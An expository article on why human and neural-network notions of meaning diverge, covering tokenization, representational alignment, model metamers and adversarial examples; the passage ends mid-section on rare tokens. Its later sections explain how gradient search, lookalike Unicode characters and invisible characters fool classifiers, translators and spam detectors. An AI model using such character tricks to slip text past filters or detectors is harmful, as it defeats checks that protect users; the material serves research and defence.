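# How human and neural-network understanding of meaning differ, and why adversarial prompts work

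## What it means for a person and a network to understand the same input

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. Developers run the network on examples, measure its errors and adjust its millions or billions of internal values, called parameters, until the errors shrink. Networks built this way now label photographs, transcribe speech and, as large language models, write text. They usually give the answer a person would give, but they reach it in a different way, and on some inputs they give a different answer. A network may give a new label to a photograph that looks unchanged to a person, or follow a string of gibberish as an instruction. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or built so that a model judges it differently from how a person would. An adversarial prompt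 is an adversarial example in the form of text for a language model or image generator.

### From text to probabilities

A language model takes in text as tokens, which may be whole words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. Before the network runs, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text and replaces each piece with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The splits don't always separate a word into its meaningful parts, and the numbers are only labels, so two tokens with close numbers are not necessarily close in meaning.

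The network then looks up each token's embedding, a vector (a long list of numbers) learned in training. Training moves the vectors of words that occur in similar contexts closer together, so related words tend to have nearby vectors. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives an example in which "age" and "epoch" lie close together and "coffee" lies far from both. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. Directions also carry information. In Word2Vec, an early word-embedding model, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is near the vector for "queen".

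A single vector for the word "bank" cannot distinguish a riverside from a business. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, addresses this by updating each token's vector in a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes in some information from earlier tokens, weighted by relevance, and further calculations transform the result. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" might start with features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. A feature here is a property of the input that the network has learned to detect, and researchers usually treat it as a direction in the vectors. The network's representation of an input is the set of numbers it computes internally for that input.

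After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

After "The cat is on the", a trained model might give "mat" the highest probability. It learned to do this by predicting the next token throughout a vast body of text, and training adjusted its parameters each time to bring the prediction closer to the actual next token. To write, the system draws a token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the distribution differs from the text drawn from it, since the same distribution yields cautious or varied prose depending on how the system samples. Developers usually train the model further on human preferences,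 which includes safety training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. An image classifier follows the same scheme, taking in pixel values and producing a probability for each label.

### Meaning defined by behaviour

A brain and a transformer have no parts in common that can be compared directly, but both respond to inputs, so a working definition of meaning can be based on their responses. Two inputs mean the same thing to a person if the person treats them alike, and to a model if its outputs for them are alike.

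For a classifier, "alike" can simply be the same label with similar confidence. For a language model, Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, propose something more exact. They represent a prompt $u$ by the scores $M(t \mid u)$ that the model gives to every possible continuation $t$, where a score is the average (geometric, per token) of the probabilities along the way. If two prompts give every continuation the same score, nothing the model would write after them can tell them apart. Otherwise the distance between prompts $u$ and $v$ is the expected gap between the logarithms of their scores,

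$$d(u,v) = \mathbb{E}_t\,\bigl|\log M(t \mid u) - \log M(t \mid v)\bigr|,$$

over continuations drawn half from one prompt and half from the other. There are infinitely many continuations, but 10 to 20 samples per prompt proved enough for a good approximation. Comparing only the next token works much less well, because a word like "The" is a likely opening after prompts of every kind.

The distances that Liu and colleagues computed largely matched human ratings of how similar two sentences are, and the match was closer for larger models. So the two kinds of sameness mostly coincide on ordinary sentences. They can differ in two ways.

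A model can respond differently to inputs that look the same to people. For example, it can label a photograph of a lion "library" after changes to the pixels too faint for anyone to see. It can also treat inputs as equivalent when people find them different or meaningless. Keller and Eisenmann describe an example from a 2023 experiment by Ullman. In a standard psychological test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the question is what that person believes is inside. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, correctly answered chocolate. Ullman then made the bag transparent. Any reader would understand that this changes the person's belief, since the popcorn is now visible, but in many such variants GPT-3.5's answers did not reflect the change.

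*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes the lion's kind of failure as too much sensitivity to changes that don't affect meaning, and the bag's kind as too little sensitivity to changes that do. Something outside the model, such as a human judge, has to decide which changes affect meaning. Vision science has a related term, metamers. *MAME*, a paper on using human feedback to search for metamers, defines them as physically different inputs that a given system processes as equivalent. Both people and networks have metamers, and *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) uses them to compare the two.

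Training a network to ignore small changes to an image can also make it miss changes that matter to people. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They took image classifiers whose output provably could not change under small alterations, and made small alterations that changed what human labellers said the image showed. The classifiers gave the same answers as before, which were now wrong.

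A definition based on behaviour has drawbacks. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that answers every question as a person would by looking up a prewritten reply. Under the definition above, inputs would mean the same to Blockhead as to a person, although, as Millière and Buckner note, philosophers generally agree that such a machine is not intelligent. The definition also leaves out the causes of behaviour. When Pi and colleagues, in a 2025 follow-up to Ullman's test, spelled out in the story what a transparent bag implies, many of the errors went away, so part of the problem was what the models knew about bags, not how they handled beliefs. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, review evidence that one output may come from several parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others. A model that matches people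 on every input tried so far may therefore be relying on a mechanism that fails on the next one.

Whether models understand anything at all is a separate dispute, and people on both sides of it can accept that a lion labelled "library" is a mismatch. Sceptics hold that a system trained only on text learns the form of language without connecting words to the things they stand for. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) argues that the models' competence is real and that linguists should use it. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a survey of 480 language-processing researchers in which 51% agreed, and 49% disagreed, that a text-only model could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as deeply divided.

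### Gradients and the first adversarial examples

Random tinkering with a photograph of a lion will almost never produce "library". Finding the right change takes a search, and the usual guide is the gradient. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a network gives to "library" for an image $x$ made up of pixel values $x_1, \dots, x_m$. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists, for each pixel value, how fast $f$ would rise if that value alone went up slightly. For a small change $r$ to the whole image,

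$$f(x+r) \approx f(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\, r_i .$$

Suppose an image had only two pixels, with a gradient of (3, −1). Brightening both by 0.01 would raise the probability by about 0.02. Brightening the first and darkening the second by the same amount would raise it by about 0.04, even though the overall change to the image is the same size. In general, among all small changes of a given length, a change along the gradient raises the output most. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has nearly 200,000 values, and the gradient gives the best direction for all of them at once.

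Training uses the same calculation, called backpropagation, to find how to adjust the parameters for a given input. A searcher keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the input instead. Because the formula holds only close to $x$, the searcher takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and steps again.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used this kind of search to look for the smallest change $r$ that makes a classifier give $x + r$ a chosen wrong label. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation method that balanced the size of the change against the network's distance from the wrong label. They succeeded with every network and every image they tried. In one randomly picked set of altered photographs, AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, labelled every picture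 "ostrich". With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the average distortion was 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

The networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested on handwritten digits were far more vulnerable to adversarial changes than to random noise. Random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about one sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. Some of the changes also fooled other networks. A second, smaller network misclassified 20.3% of the digits altered to fool the first, but made no errors under stronger random noise. In the opposite direction, the error rate was only 6.6%. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, concluded from results like these that even classifiers with excellent test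 scores are "not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels.

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) soon demonstrated the other kind of mismatch. A program mutated random images, kept whichever ones the network labelled with the most confidence, and repeated the process over thousands of generations. The team had hoped for recognisable pictures, but for digits the program produced static that the network classed as particular numerals with 99.99% confidence, in fewer than 50 generations. Photographic categories were harder. After 20,000 generations of pixel-by-pixel mutation, the median confidence was only about 22%, though in 45 of the 1,000 categories an image that looked like noise passed 99%. A second method, which evolved regular patterns instead of single pixels, reached a median of 88%. Following the gradient also produced mostly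 unrecognisable images that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence.

Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the networks with the fooling images as a separate category. This did not protect the digit network. Even after 15 rounds, breeding produced new images that fooled it. For the photograph network, median confidence in such images fell from 88% to 12%. They suspected that the patterned images were easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. If so, the photograph network had learned to recognize images made by one method and might still be fooled by images made by others.

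### Why text is different

A digital image is made of discrete pixel values, but they are so finely spaced that someone searching for an adversarial input can treat them as continuous. A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, with no intermediate values between tokens, so it cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small amount.

This makes the gradient harder to use. Embeddings are continuous, so a searcher can compute a gradient with respect to the vector for "cat" and find the direction in which to move it. But a small step in that direction ends at a vector that belongs to no token, so nobody can type it. The gradient can still roughly predict the effect of swapping one token for another. Replacing a token with embedding $e$ by one with embedding $e'$ should change the searcher's objective $f$ by about $\nabla f \cdot (e' - e)$. The searcher can rank the whole vocabulary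 by this estimate and run the model on the most promising candidates. The estimate is reliable only for small moves, though, and swapping tokens is a large one, so many candidates will do worse than predicted. Testing every string isn't feasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens.

Because text is discrete, it also lacks an easy test of whether two inputs are the same to a person. People don't notice a small enough change to an image, so a researcher can simply limit the size of $r$. Limiting the number of changed tokens doesn't ensure that a text means the same thing. Inserting "not" adds one token and reverses the meaning of a sentence, while a good paraphrase may keep the meaning even if it replaces every token. To get pairs of texts that are the same to people, researchers have to ask people, rely on paraphrase, or use characters that look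 identical on screen but that the model receives as different numbers.

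## How closely model concepts match human concepts

Researchers can compare a model with people by collecting the similarities that each assigns to the same set of things. They call the degree of match representational alignment. It is fairly high for everyday objects, where models group animals with animals and food with food much as people do. Models differ from people in which members of a group they treat as typical, and in which properties make two things alike.

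### Measuring the match

The simplest way to collect similarity judgments is to ask for ratings. Ogg (2024) had language models rate the similarity of pairs of words or images from 0 to 100, and imitated a group of participants by giving the models various surnames and titles. Ratings depend on how each participant uses the scale, since one may give a 70 where another would give a 50.

The odd-one-out task avoids this problem. A participant sees three objects, such as an orange, a banana and a basketball, and picks the one that fits least. That choice marks the other two as the most similar pair. The similarity of two objects is the share of trials in which neither is picked, measured over many trials with different third objects. Much recent work relies on one public collection of human answers, in which 12,340 people made 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects from an image database called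 THINGS. Those objects can form about 1.06 billion triplets, so the choices cover less than half a percent.

Typicality ratings measure only how good an example something is of its category. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, though they agree that both are birds.

A model can take these tests by answering in words, or researchers can compute answers from its representations. For a triplet, they take the dot product of each pair of vectors, multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. The object left out of the pair with the largest dot product is the odd one out.

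Suppose ten people judge an orange, a banana, a basketball and a hockey stick, three at a time. The four objects form four triplets, and each pair appears in two of them, so each pair can be kept together up to 20 times. Eight people keep the orange and the banana together when the third object is the basketball, and all ten do when it is the hockey stick, so the similarity of orange and banana is 18/20, or 0.9. An image network then judges the same triplets ten times, with new photographs each time, and relies more on shape and colour than the people do.

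| Pair | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Orange, banana | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Basketball, hockey stick | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Orange, basketball | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Banana, hockey stick | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Orange, hockey stick | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Banana, basketball | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Each column holds the contents of a similarity matrix, a grid with a row and a column for every object. Representational similarity analysis compares two such matrices by correlating their entries. If $h_p$ is the human similarity for pair $p$ and $m_p$ is the network's, the correlation is

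$$r = \frac{\sum_p (h_p-\bar h)(m_p-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_p (h_p-\bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_p (m_p-\bar m)^2}} .$$

Both averages are 1/3 here. The numerator is 0.213 and the denominator is 0.686, so $r$ is about 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The mismatch arises because people went by what the objects are for and the network went by how they look, but $r$ measures only the size of the mismatch.

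To find causes, researchers fit a set of dimensions to the choices. Each object gets a list of non-negative weights, most of them zero, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until they predict the choices as well as possible. In the example, a dimension with high weights for the orange and the banana would help predict people's choices, and one with high weights for the orange and the basketball would help predict the network's. People then look at the objects with the highest weights and name the dimension, for example "food" or "round".

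### Agreement on broad categories

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the odd-one-out task to GPT-3.5, using written descriptions of the objects, and to Gemini Pro Vision, an early Google model that accepts images, using pictures. Each model made about 4.7 million choices, matching the human trials, and Du and colleagues fitted 66 dimensions to each set. They then assigned each of 1,112 objects from 18 categories to the category whose average position was nearest. This gave the right category for 83.4% of objects with GPT-3.5's dimensions, 78.3% with Gemini's and 87.1% with people's, compared with about 10% by chance. The task made no reference to categories, so the grouping came from the similarity choices alone.

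*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) found similar evidence in models' internal vectors. The researchers digitised three classic psychology experiments from the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and extracted embeddings for the items from more than 40 language models. A clustering algorithm then sorted the items by nearness into as many groups as people had used. On a measure where 0 is chance level and 1 means identical groupings, the overlap with the human categories averaged about 0.45 for the input embeddings and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. In one model that the researchers followed through training, most of this structure appeared within the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps.

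Larger models did not match people much better. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters that learned by filling in missing words, scored 0.60, as well as or better than some models a hundred times its size. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, also found that size made little difference. They asked 77 openly available models, with 100 million to 42 billion parameters, which of two objects was more similar to a third, and collected 35,000 answers from each model about a set of 128 objects. The best matches came from models with instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of following instructions, and from models with larger attention heads, the units that carry out attention. Instruction tuning may help partly by making models better at taking the test, since a model that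 has not learned to answer questions will answer less consistently, however closely its concepts match people's.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that how closely an image network's representations match human judgments depends heavily on its training images and training objective, and hardly at all on its scale or architecture. The networks represented food and animals much as people do, but matched people less closely on royal and sports-related objects. A linear transformation of the networks' vectors, learned from human choices, also improved the match on other sets of human judgments.

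*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that representations a model learns only from predicting text can predict how similar people judge objects to be, and that they correspond to patterns of brain activity. But the agreement seems to depend on the kind of property. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared ratings of about 4,442 words by people and by language models. The models' ratings were close to people's for properties that have little to do with the body, but not for those tied to the senses and movement.

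### Typicality

The match is weaker within categories. Shani and colleagues measured how typical an item is for a model by the cosine similarity between the item's embedding and that of its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", then compared the resulting ranking with people's typicality ratings. The rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most of the next-token predictors, the type of model behind today's chatbots. The layers that separated categories best matched human typicality ratings less well than the input embeddings did. A model may therefore group both robins and penguins with birds without representing robins as more typical birds.

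Shani and colleagues think that the models compress more than people do. Their score for a grouping $C$ of items $X$ adds the information that the groups keep about individual items to the spread within each group:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2 .$$

Here $e_i$ is an item's embedding, $\bar e_c$ is the centre of its group and $\beta$ sets the balance between the terms. Sorting the four objects above into fruit and sports equipment keeps one bit of information, because knowing the group halves the possibilities. Putting them all in a single group keeps none, but the members lie further apart. A lower total means a more compact grouping. The groups found in the models' embeddings scored lower than the human categories for every number of groups tried. Shani and colleagues conclude that people accept some inefficiency in return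 for richer and more flexible concepts.

The typicality result is stronger evidence than the compression result. The clustering algorithm reduces the squared distances in the second term, so its groups have an advantage over categories that people formed for other reasons. The score was also unrelated to the models' results on a standard test of knowledge.

The typicality figures also depend on how researchers measure a model's concepts. Du and colleagues compared two methods on Qwen2-VL, an open model that takes in images. Similarities computed from the model's choices correlated with people's at 0.70, but those computed from its internal vectors correlated at only 0.42. For the text model Llama 3.1, the two methods gave 0.51 and 0.49. Internal vectors can also give better results than a model's answers. In *Can Language Model Understand Word Semantics as A Chatbot?* (2024), Zhao, Zhang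 and colleagues asked early models whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The models' answers were no better than chance, but a simple classifier trained on their internal vectors got up to 65% right.

Low typicality correlations in embeddings don't show that a current chatbot would rank birds oddly if asked. Shani and colleagues needed access to the embeddings, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

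### The same choice from different properties

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the properties behind the odd-one-out choices of VGG-16, an image classifier that vision scientists often use as a model of human sight. They used the layer just before the labels to compute the network's choices for 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. The network's similarity matrix correlated with the human one at 0.55. The researchers fitted 70 dimensions to the network's choices and 68 to people's. Two experts then classified each dimension as semantic, visual or mixed, without knowing whether it came from the network or from people.

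Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while the network had a far larger share of visual and mixed ones, such as "round" and "green". Four other networks showed the same tendency, though it was weaker in one of them, CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions.

Even dimensions that looked alike had different contents. One of the network's dimensions seemed to represent animals, but some animal photographs scored very low on it, while cages and wire mesh scored high. Another seemed to represent string, but it also included other objects that may have had only thin, curved shapes in common. Mahner and colleagues then removed dimensions one at a time to see which mattered most for a given choice. In a sizeable share of triplets, the network and people chose the same odd one out based on different properties.

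The language models in Du and colleagues' study differed from people in the opposite way. Dimensions for "white", "red", "black", "tubular" and "spherical" appeared only in the human data, although a few of Gemini's dimensions reflected shape and colour. The models had narrower categories that were absent from the human data, including vegetables, headwear and livestock. People can tell a vegetable from a nut, as Du and colleagues note, but they seem to have grouped both under food when making these choices.

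Together, the studies suggest that people rely on both appearance and meaning, but mostly on meaning. A network trained to label pictures relies more on appearance than people do, and models trained on language rely on it less. Agreement between models and people can be low for judgments that depend mostly on the senses. According to the conference abstract *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o and human participants chose the same odd one out in 47% of triplets of materials, compared with 33% expected by chance.

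### Model metamers

Odd-one-out tests use real things that people recognise. Feather and colleagues tested whether a network and people still agree on unnatural images. They fed a natural image to a network and recorded the numbers it computed at a chosen layer. Then they started from random noise and used the gradient to change the pixels until the image produced nearly the same numbers at that layer. The result is called a model metamer, an image that the network represents in nearly the same way as the original from that layer on.

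They kept a metamer only if its numbers matched the original's far more closely than two random images' numbers would match each other, and the network gave it the same label as the original. The evolved fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues had to match only on the final label.

People then saw each metamer and chose one of 16 categories for it. Feather and colleagues didn't require metamers to look identical to the originals, because a network trained to recognise objects can reasonably ignore details such as the exact position of a shadow. If it ignores only details that people don't need to recognise an object, its metamers should still look like the right kind of object.

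For all ten standard image networks, people recognised metamers from deeper layers less often. Metamers from the early layers closely resembled the original images. For the latest layers, human recognition was close to the chance level of about 6%, and many of the images looked like noise. People's wrong answers had no detectable pattern, so the images didn't seem to suggest some other object to them. The networks recognised these images as well as the originals.

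This happens because a network cannot recover information that it discarded at an earlier layer. If two images give identical numbers at layer five, every later layer computes the same results for both. The set of images that share a representation can therefore only stay the same or grow with depth, and in these networks it grew to include images that mean nothing to people.

The same thing happened with sound. Listeners heard metamers generated from two speech-recognition networks and had to pick the word from a list of 793. They rarely could when the metamers came from late layers. Late-layer metamers were also hard to recognise when networks were trained without labels or to rely less on texture. Adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples as training data, made metamers easier to recognise, but those from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural images.

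A test on natural images can't detect this difference. When a network and a person both label a photograph "dog", they may be using different features, because the photograph contains the outline and the legs as well as whatever pattern the network relies on. A metamer only has to keep what the network uses, so it shows whether a person can recognise the object from that alone. Whether people could do so varied between networks. When people couldn't recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either, which suggests that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to it.

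### Instructions that early language models did not need

A language model can likewise treat prompts as equivalent when they mean quite different things to people. Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, using a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates to go around the two sentences. Some described the task correctly, for instance by asking whether the first sentence justified the second. Others gave the wrong task, such as judging whether the text was sports news. A third group inserted an irrelevant remark, such as a cooking tip about bonito flakes, and a fourth added no text.

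The models then learned from a few solved examples. Every model tested learned as fast with the irrelevant remark as with the proper instruction, including GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, which received 16 examples in its prompt. The models did better with proper instructions than with at least one kind of misleading template, and they usually did much worse with templates that had no added text.

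The answer words mattered much more than the instructions. After 32 examples, one model was 22 percentage points more accurate when "yes" meant "follows" and "no" meant "doesn't follow" than when the two were swapped. An irrelevant template with "yes" and "no" as the answers often beat a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog", although a person could learn to use "cat" and "dog" this way from a single sentence.

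Webson and Pavlick answer the objection that a sensible person with solved examples to study would ignore a useless instruction too. They reply that models that ignored the template would have done equally well with all of them, and they didn't. The objection also doesn't apply to results without examples. T0++, a model trained on many instruction datasets, was the only one that did significantly better with proper instructions than with every other kind of template. Yet it scored 78% when the template asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so if it had judged grammar, it would have answered yes every time and scored about 53%.

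Later models do use simple instructions. In the odd-one-out task, GPT-3.5 had to name the item least like the others, and its choices produced human-like categories. A model that ignored the wording and named a closely associated item would not have produced them. Studdiford and colleagues' finding that instruction-tuned models match people most closely is also consistent with this. However, neither study compared proper instructions with irrelevant ones, so they don't show how much of the earlier insensitivity to instructions remains in current models.

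### Model-written text that is hard for people

The gap also affects people who read what models write. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, counted constructions that earlier experiments had linked to reading difficulty. These include stacks of three or more nouns, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), clauses that leave out an optional "that", and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one (a conversation "is eating its own tail"). The texts came from chats, coding sessions and essays by 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier.

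All nine models used inanimate subjects of this kind, and rare word sequences, more often than people did in comparable writing. Most also used more stacked nouns and longer grammatical dependencies. Clark and colleagues then translated each model's sentences into Japanese and back, which changes the wording but keeps roughly the same content. Most of the difficult constructions became rarer, which suggests the models could have said the same things more plainly.

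Translation tends to make any text more conventional, so some of that drop may come from the method. But text from the small Llama models changed little under the same treatment, which suggests the method isn't the whole explanation. Within the Olmo family of open models, the effect was larger in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model, and larger still in the model trained to reason. The trend isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons.

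Clark and colleagues suspect training for mathematics and code is responsible. It rewards correct answers, whether or not a person can follow the wording, and limited context space favours brevity. To test this, they trained a small model to turn structured records into sentences and penalised it for length. Under the strongest form of this training, the model left out the optional "that" more than 98% of the time, and did the same in phrases it wasn't trained on. People are more likely to keep "that" when the words after it are harder to predict.

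The experiment shows that such a pressure can change a model's grammar, but not that it did so in the commercial models. Clark and colleagues infer the difficulty from earlier reading research and do not report testing readers on the new texts. Their account does fit the fact that a reader's memory for the start of a long sentence fades by its end, while a transformer can still attend to every word.

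### From ordinary inputs to unusual ones

Similarity tests use items from everyday life, where many properties occur together. If we replace the banana in the toy example with an apple and the basketball with a cricket bat, all the round things are fruit and all the long things are sports equipment. A network that sorts by shape alone would then agree with people on every triplet, and the correlation would be close to 1. The difference would appear only if the test included an item like the basketball, which is round but isn't a fruit.

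Someone who searches for an adversarial input is looking for a case like the basketball, where the properties the model uses lead to a different answer from the properties people use. The search can also combine properties in ways that no natural object does. A high score on ordinary items therefore does little to rule out such inputs. Three of the first five image networks that Feather and colleagues tested ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting brain responses, yet people couldn't recognise the metamers generated from their late layers.

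Studies that identify dimensions are more useful here than a single correlation, because they suggest where to look for mistakes. If cages and wire mesh score high on a network's "animal" dimension, pictures of them are a sensible place to start. Studdiford and colleagues also cite evidence that models more closely aligned with humans tend to be harder to fool with adversarial examples. But how a model handles one kind of unusual input may not predict how it handles another. Among 25 image networks that had all undergone adversarial training, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between resistance to small adversarial changes and how well people recognised the networks' metamers.

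## How splitting text into tokens makes identical-looking text different

A language model receives only token numbers, not the letters a person sees on the screen. Two texts that look the same to a person can therefore reach the model as different lists of numbers, and a text that looks ordinary can be unusual for the model. This difference arises before the network calculates anything, so it is the earliest point at which a person and a model can diverge.

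### Byte-pair encoding

Most language models build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which began as a way to compress data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for translation. Translation networks at the time typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not produce any word outside it. This was a serious limitation in German, where writers freely form new compounds. A vocabulary of word pieces lets a network assemble words it has never seen.

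The method starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often. Sennrich and colleagues' sample program runs on four words: "low" (5 occurrences), "lower" (2), "newest" (6) and "widest" (3). Each word ends with a marker, written here as "·". The pair "e" and "s" occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". No other pair is more frequent, and the program breaks ties by taking the pair it came across first, so "es" becomes the first new token. The program then counts again with "es" as a single piece.

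| Step | Pair joined | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· |
| 9 | low + · | 5 | low· |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi |

To split a new text, the tokenizer breaks each word into characters and applies the same joins in the same order. The word "lowest" isn't on the list, but it comes out as "low" and "est·", which is how a linguist might divide it. Small changes to the text can give much less sensible results:

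| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| low | low· |
| lowest | low, est· |
| Low | L, o, w, · |
| lo w | lo, ·, w, · |
| lowist | low, i, s, t, · |

Capitalizing the "l" turns one token into four, because the program learned to join "o" only to a lowercase "l". A stray space has a similar effect, and the misspelling "lowist" loses the "est" ending it should share with "widest".

Tokenizers for current models are trained on far more text, and many start from bytes, the units in which computers store characters. They usually attach a space to the beginning of a word instead of marking its end, so "cat" at the start of a line and " cat" in the middle of a sentence can be separate vocabulary entries with unrelated numbers. Both are common, so a model can learn in training that they mean the same thing, but it has much less opportunity to learn this about rare forms.

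### Characters that people cannot tell apart

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes many characters that look alike. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "a" have the same shape in most fonts but different numbers. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) entered "paypal" into Google Translate and got the correct Russian output. When they replaced a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic one, they got the Russian word for "father".

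Boucher and colleagues also tested characters that take up no space on the screen, control characters that change the order in which letters appear, and characters that delete their neighbours. In one example, a reader sees an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the stored text that the translation system uses contains 4321.

In the models tested, a character outside the vocabulary becomes a general "unknown" token. An invisible character in the middle of a word can break it into shorter words. A lookalike character prevents the usual joins, so in the toy vocabulary above, "low" with a Cyrillic "o" would split into four pieces, as "Low" does.

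The tests covered eight systems and five kinds of task. For each text, a search program looked for the most damaging places to make up to five changes. One system, which judged whether two sentences contradicted each other, gave a 99.8% probability of contradiction to the pair "Oh, what a fool I feel!" and "I am beyond proud", but only 0.3% after the program inserted invisible characters. With five changes, the program could make this system give a chosen answer in up to 80% of attempts, compared with about 33% for unaltered text. The performance of IBM's detector of abusive comments fell by up to 75%, though invisible characters had no effect on it or on two other systems. Boucher and colleagues suggest that these three systems' tokenizers discard invisible characters, or that the training data contained them.

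People have little trouble reading text even when the substitution is visible. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) compared people and language systems on text in which similar-looking characters replaced the normal ones. The systems did substantially worse, while people were affected mildly or not at all. Models of that time had no built-in information about which characters look alike, so they represented a letter and its lookalike as no more similar than any other two symbols.

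The change to the photograph of a lion was tiny both to the eye and in the network's input. Swapping in a lookalike letter is also invisible to the reader, but it replaces whole tokens in the model's input, so it is less surprising that the output changes.

It is also easier to repair, because software can normalise the text before the model receives it, converting different encodings of the same visible text into one standard form. The software can delete invisible characters, replace lookalikes with their common equivalents, and put the stored letters in the order they appear on screen. Boucher and colleagues also tried a more general method, which draws the text as an image and reads it back with optical character recognition. On a translation system, this stopped every attack that used invisible, reordering or deletion characters, and most of those that used lookalikes. But the recognition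 software made some mistakes on ordinary text, which lowered the system's translation score by 6.2% even on unaltered input. Lookalikes are the hardest to normalise because someone has to decide which characters count as equivalent, and Unicode had 143,859 characters when Boucher and colleagues wrote. Some applications also need to keep invisible characters, so their tokenizers need entries for them.

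The 2021 figures come from systems built for single tasks, so they are a poor guide to how much a current chatbot would lose. A tokenizer that starts from bytes can represent any character without an "unknown" token, but it still gives the model different tokens for a lookalike. Some everyday systems still have this weakness. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that both invisible characters and lookalikes could deceive spam detectors. The altered text messages arrived with these characters intact and looked the same as normal text on Android phones and iPhones.

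### Tokens that a model has hardly seen

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from different text. A string may be common enough in the tokenizer's text to get its own token but almost never occur in the model's training text. The model then has a token for the string but has learned almost nothing about what it means.

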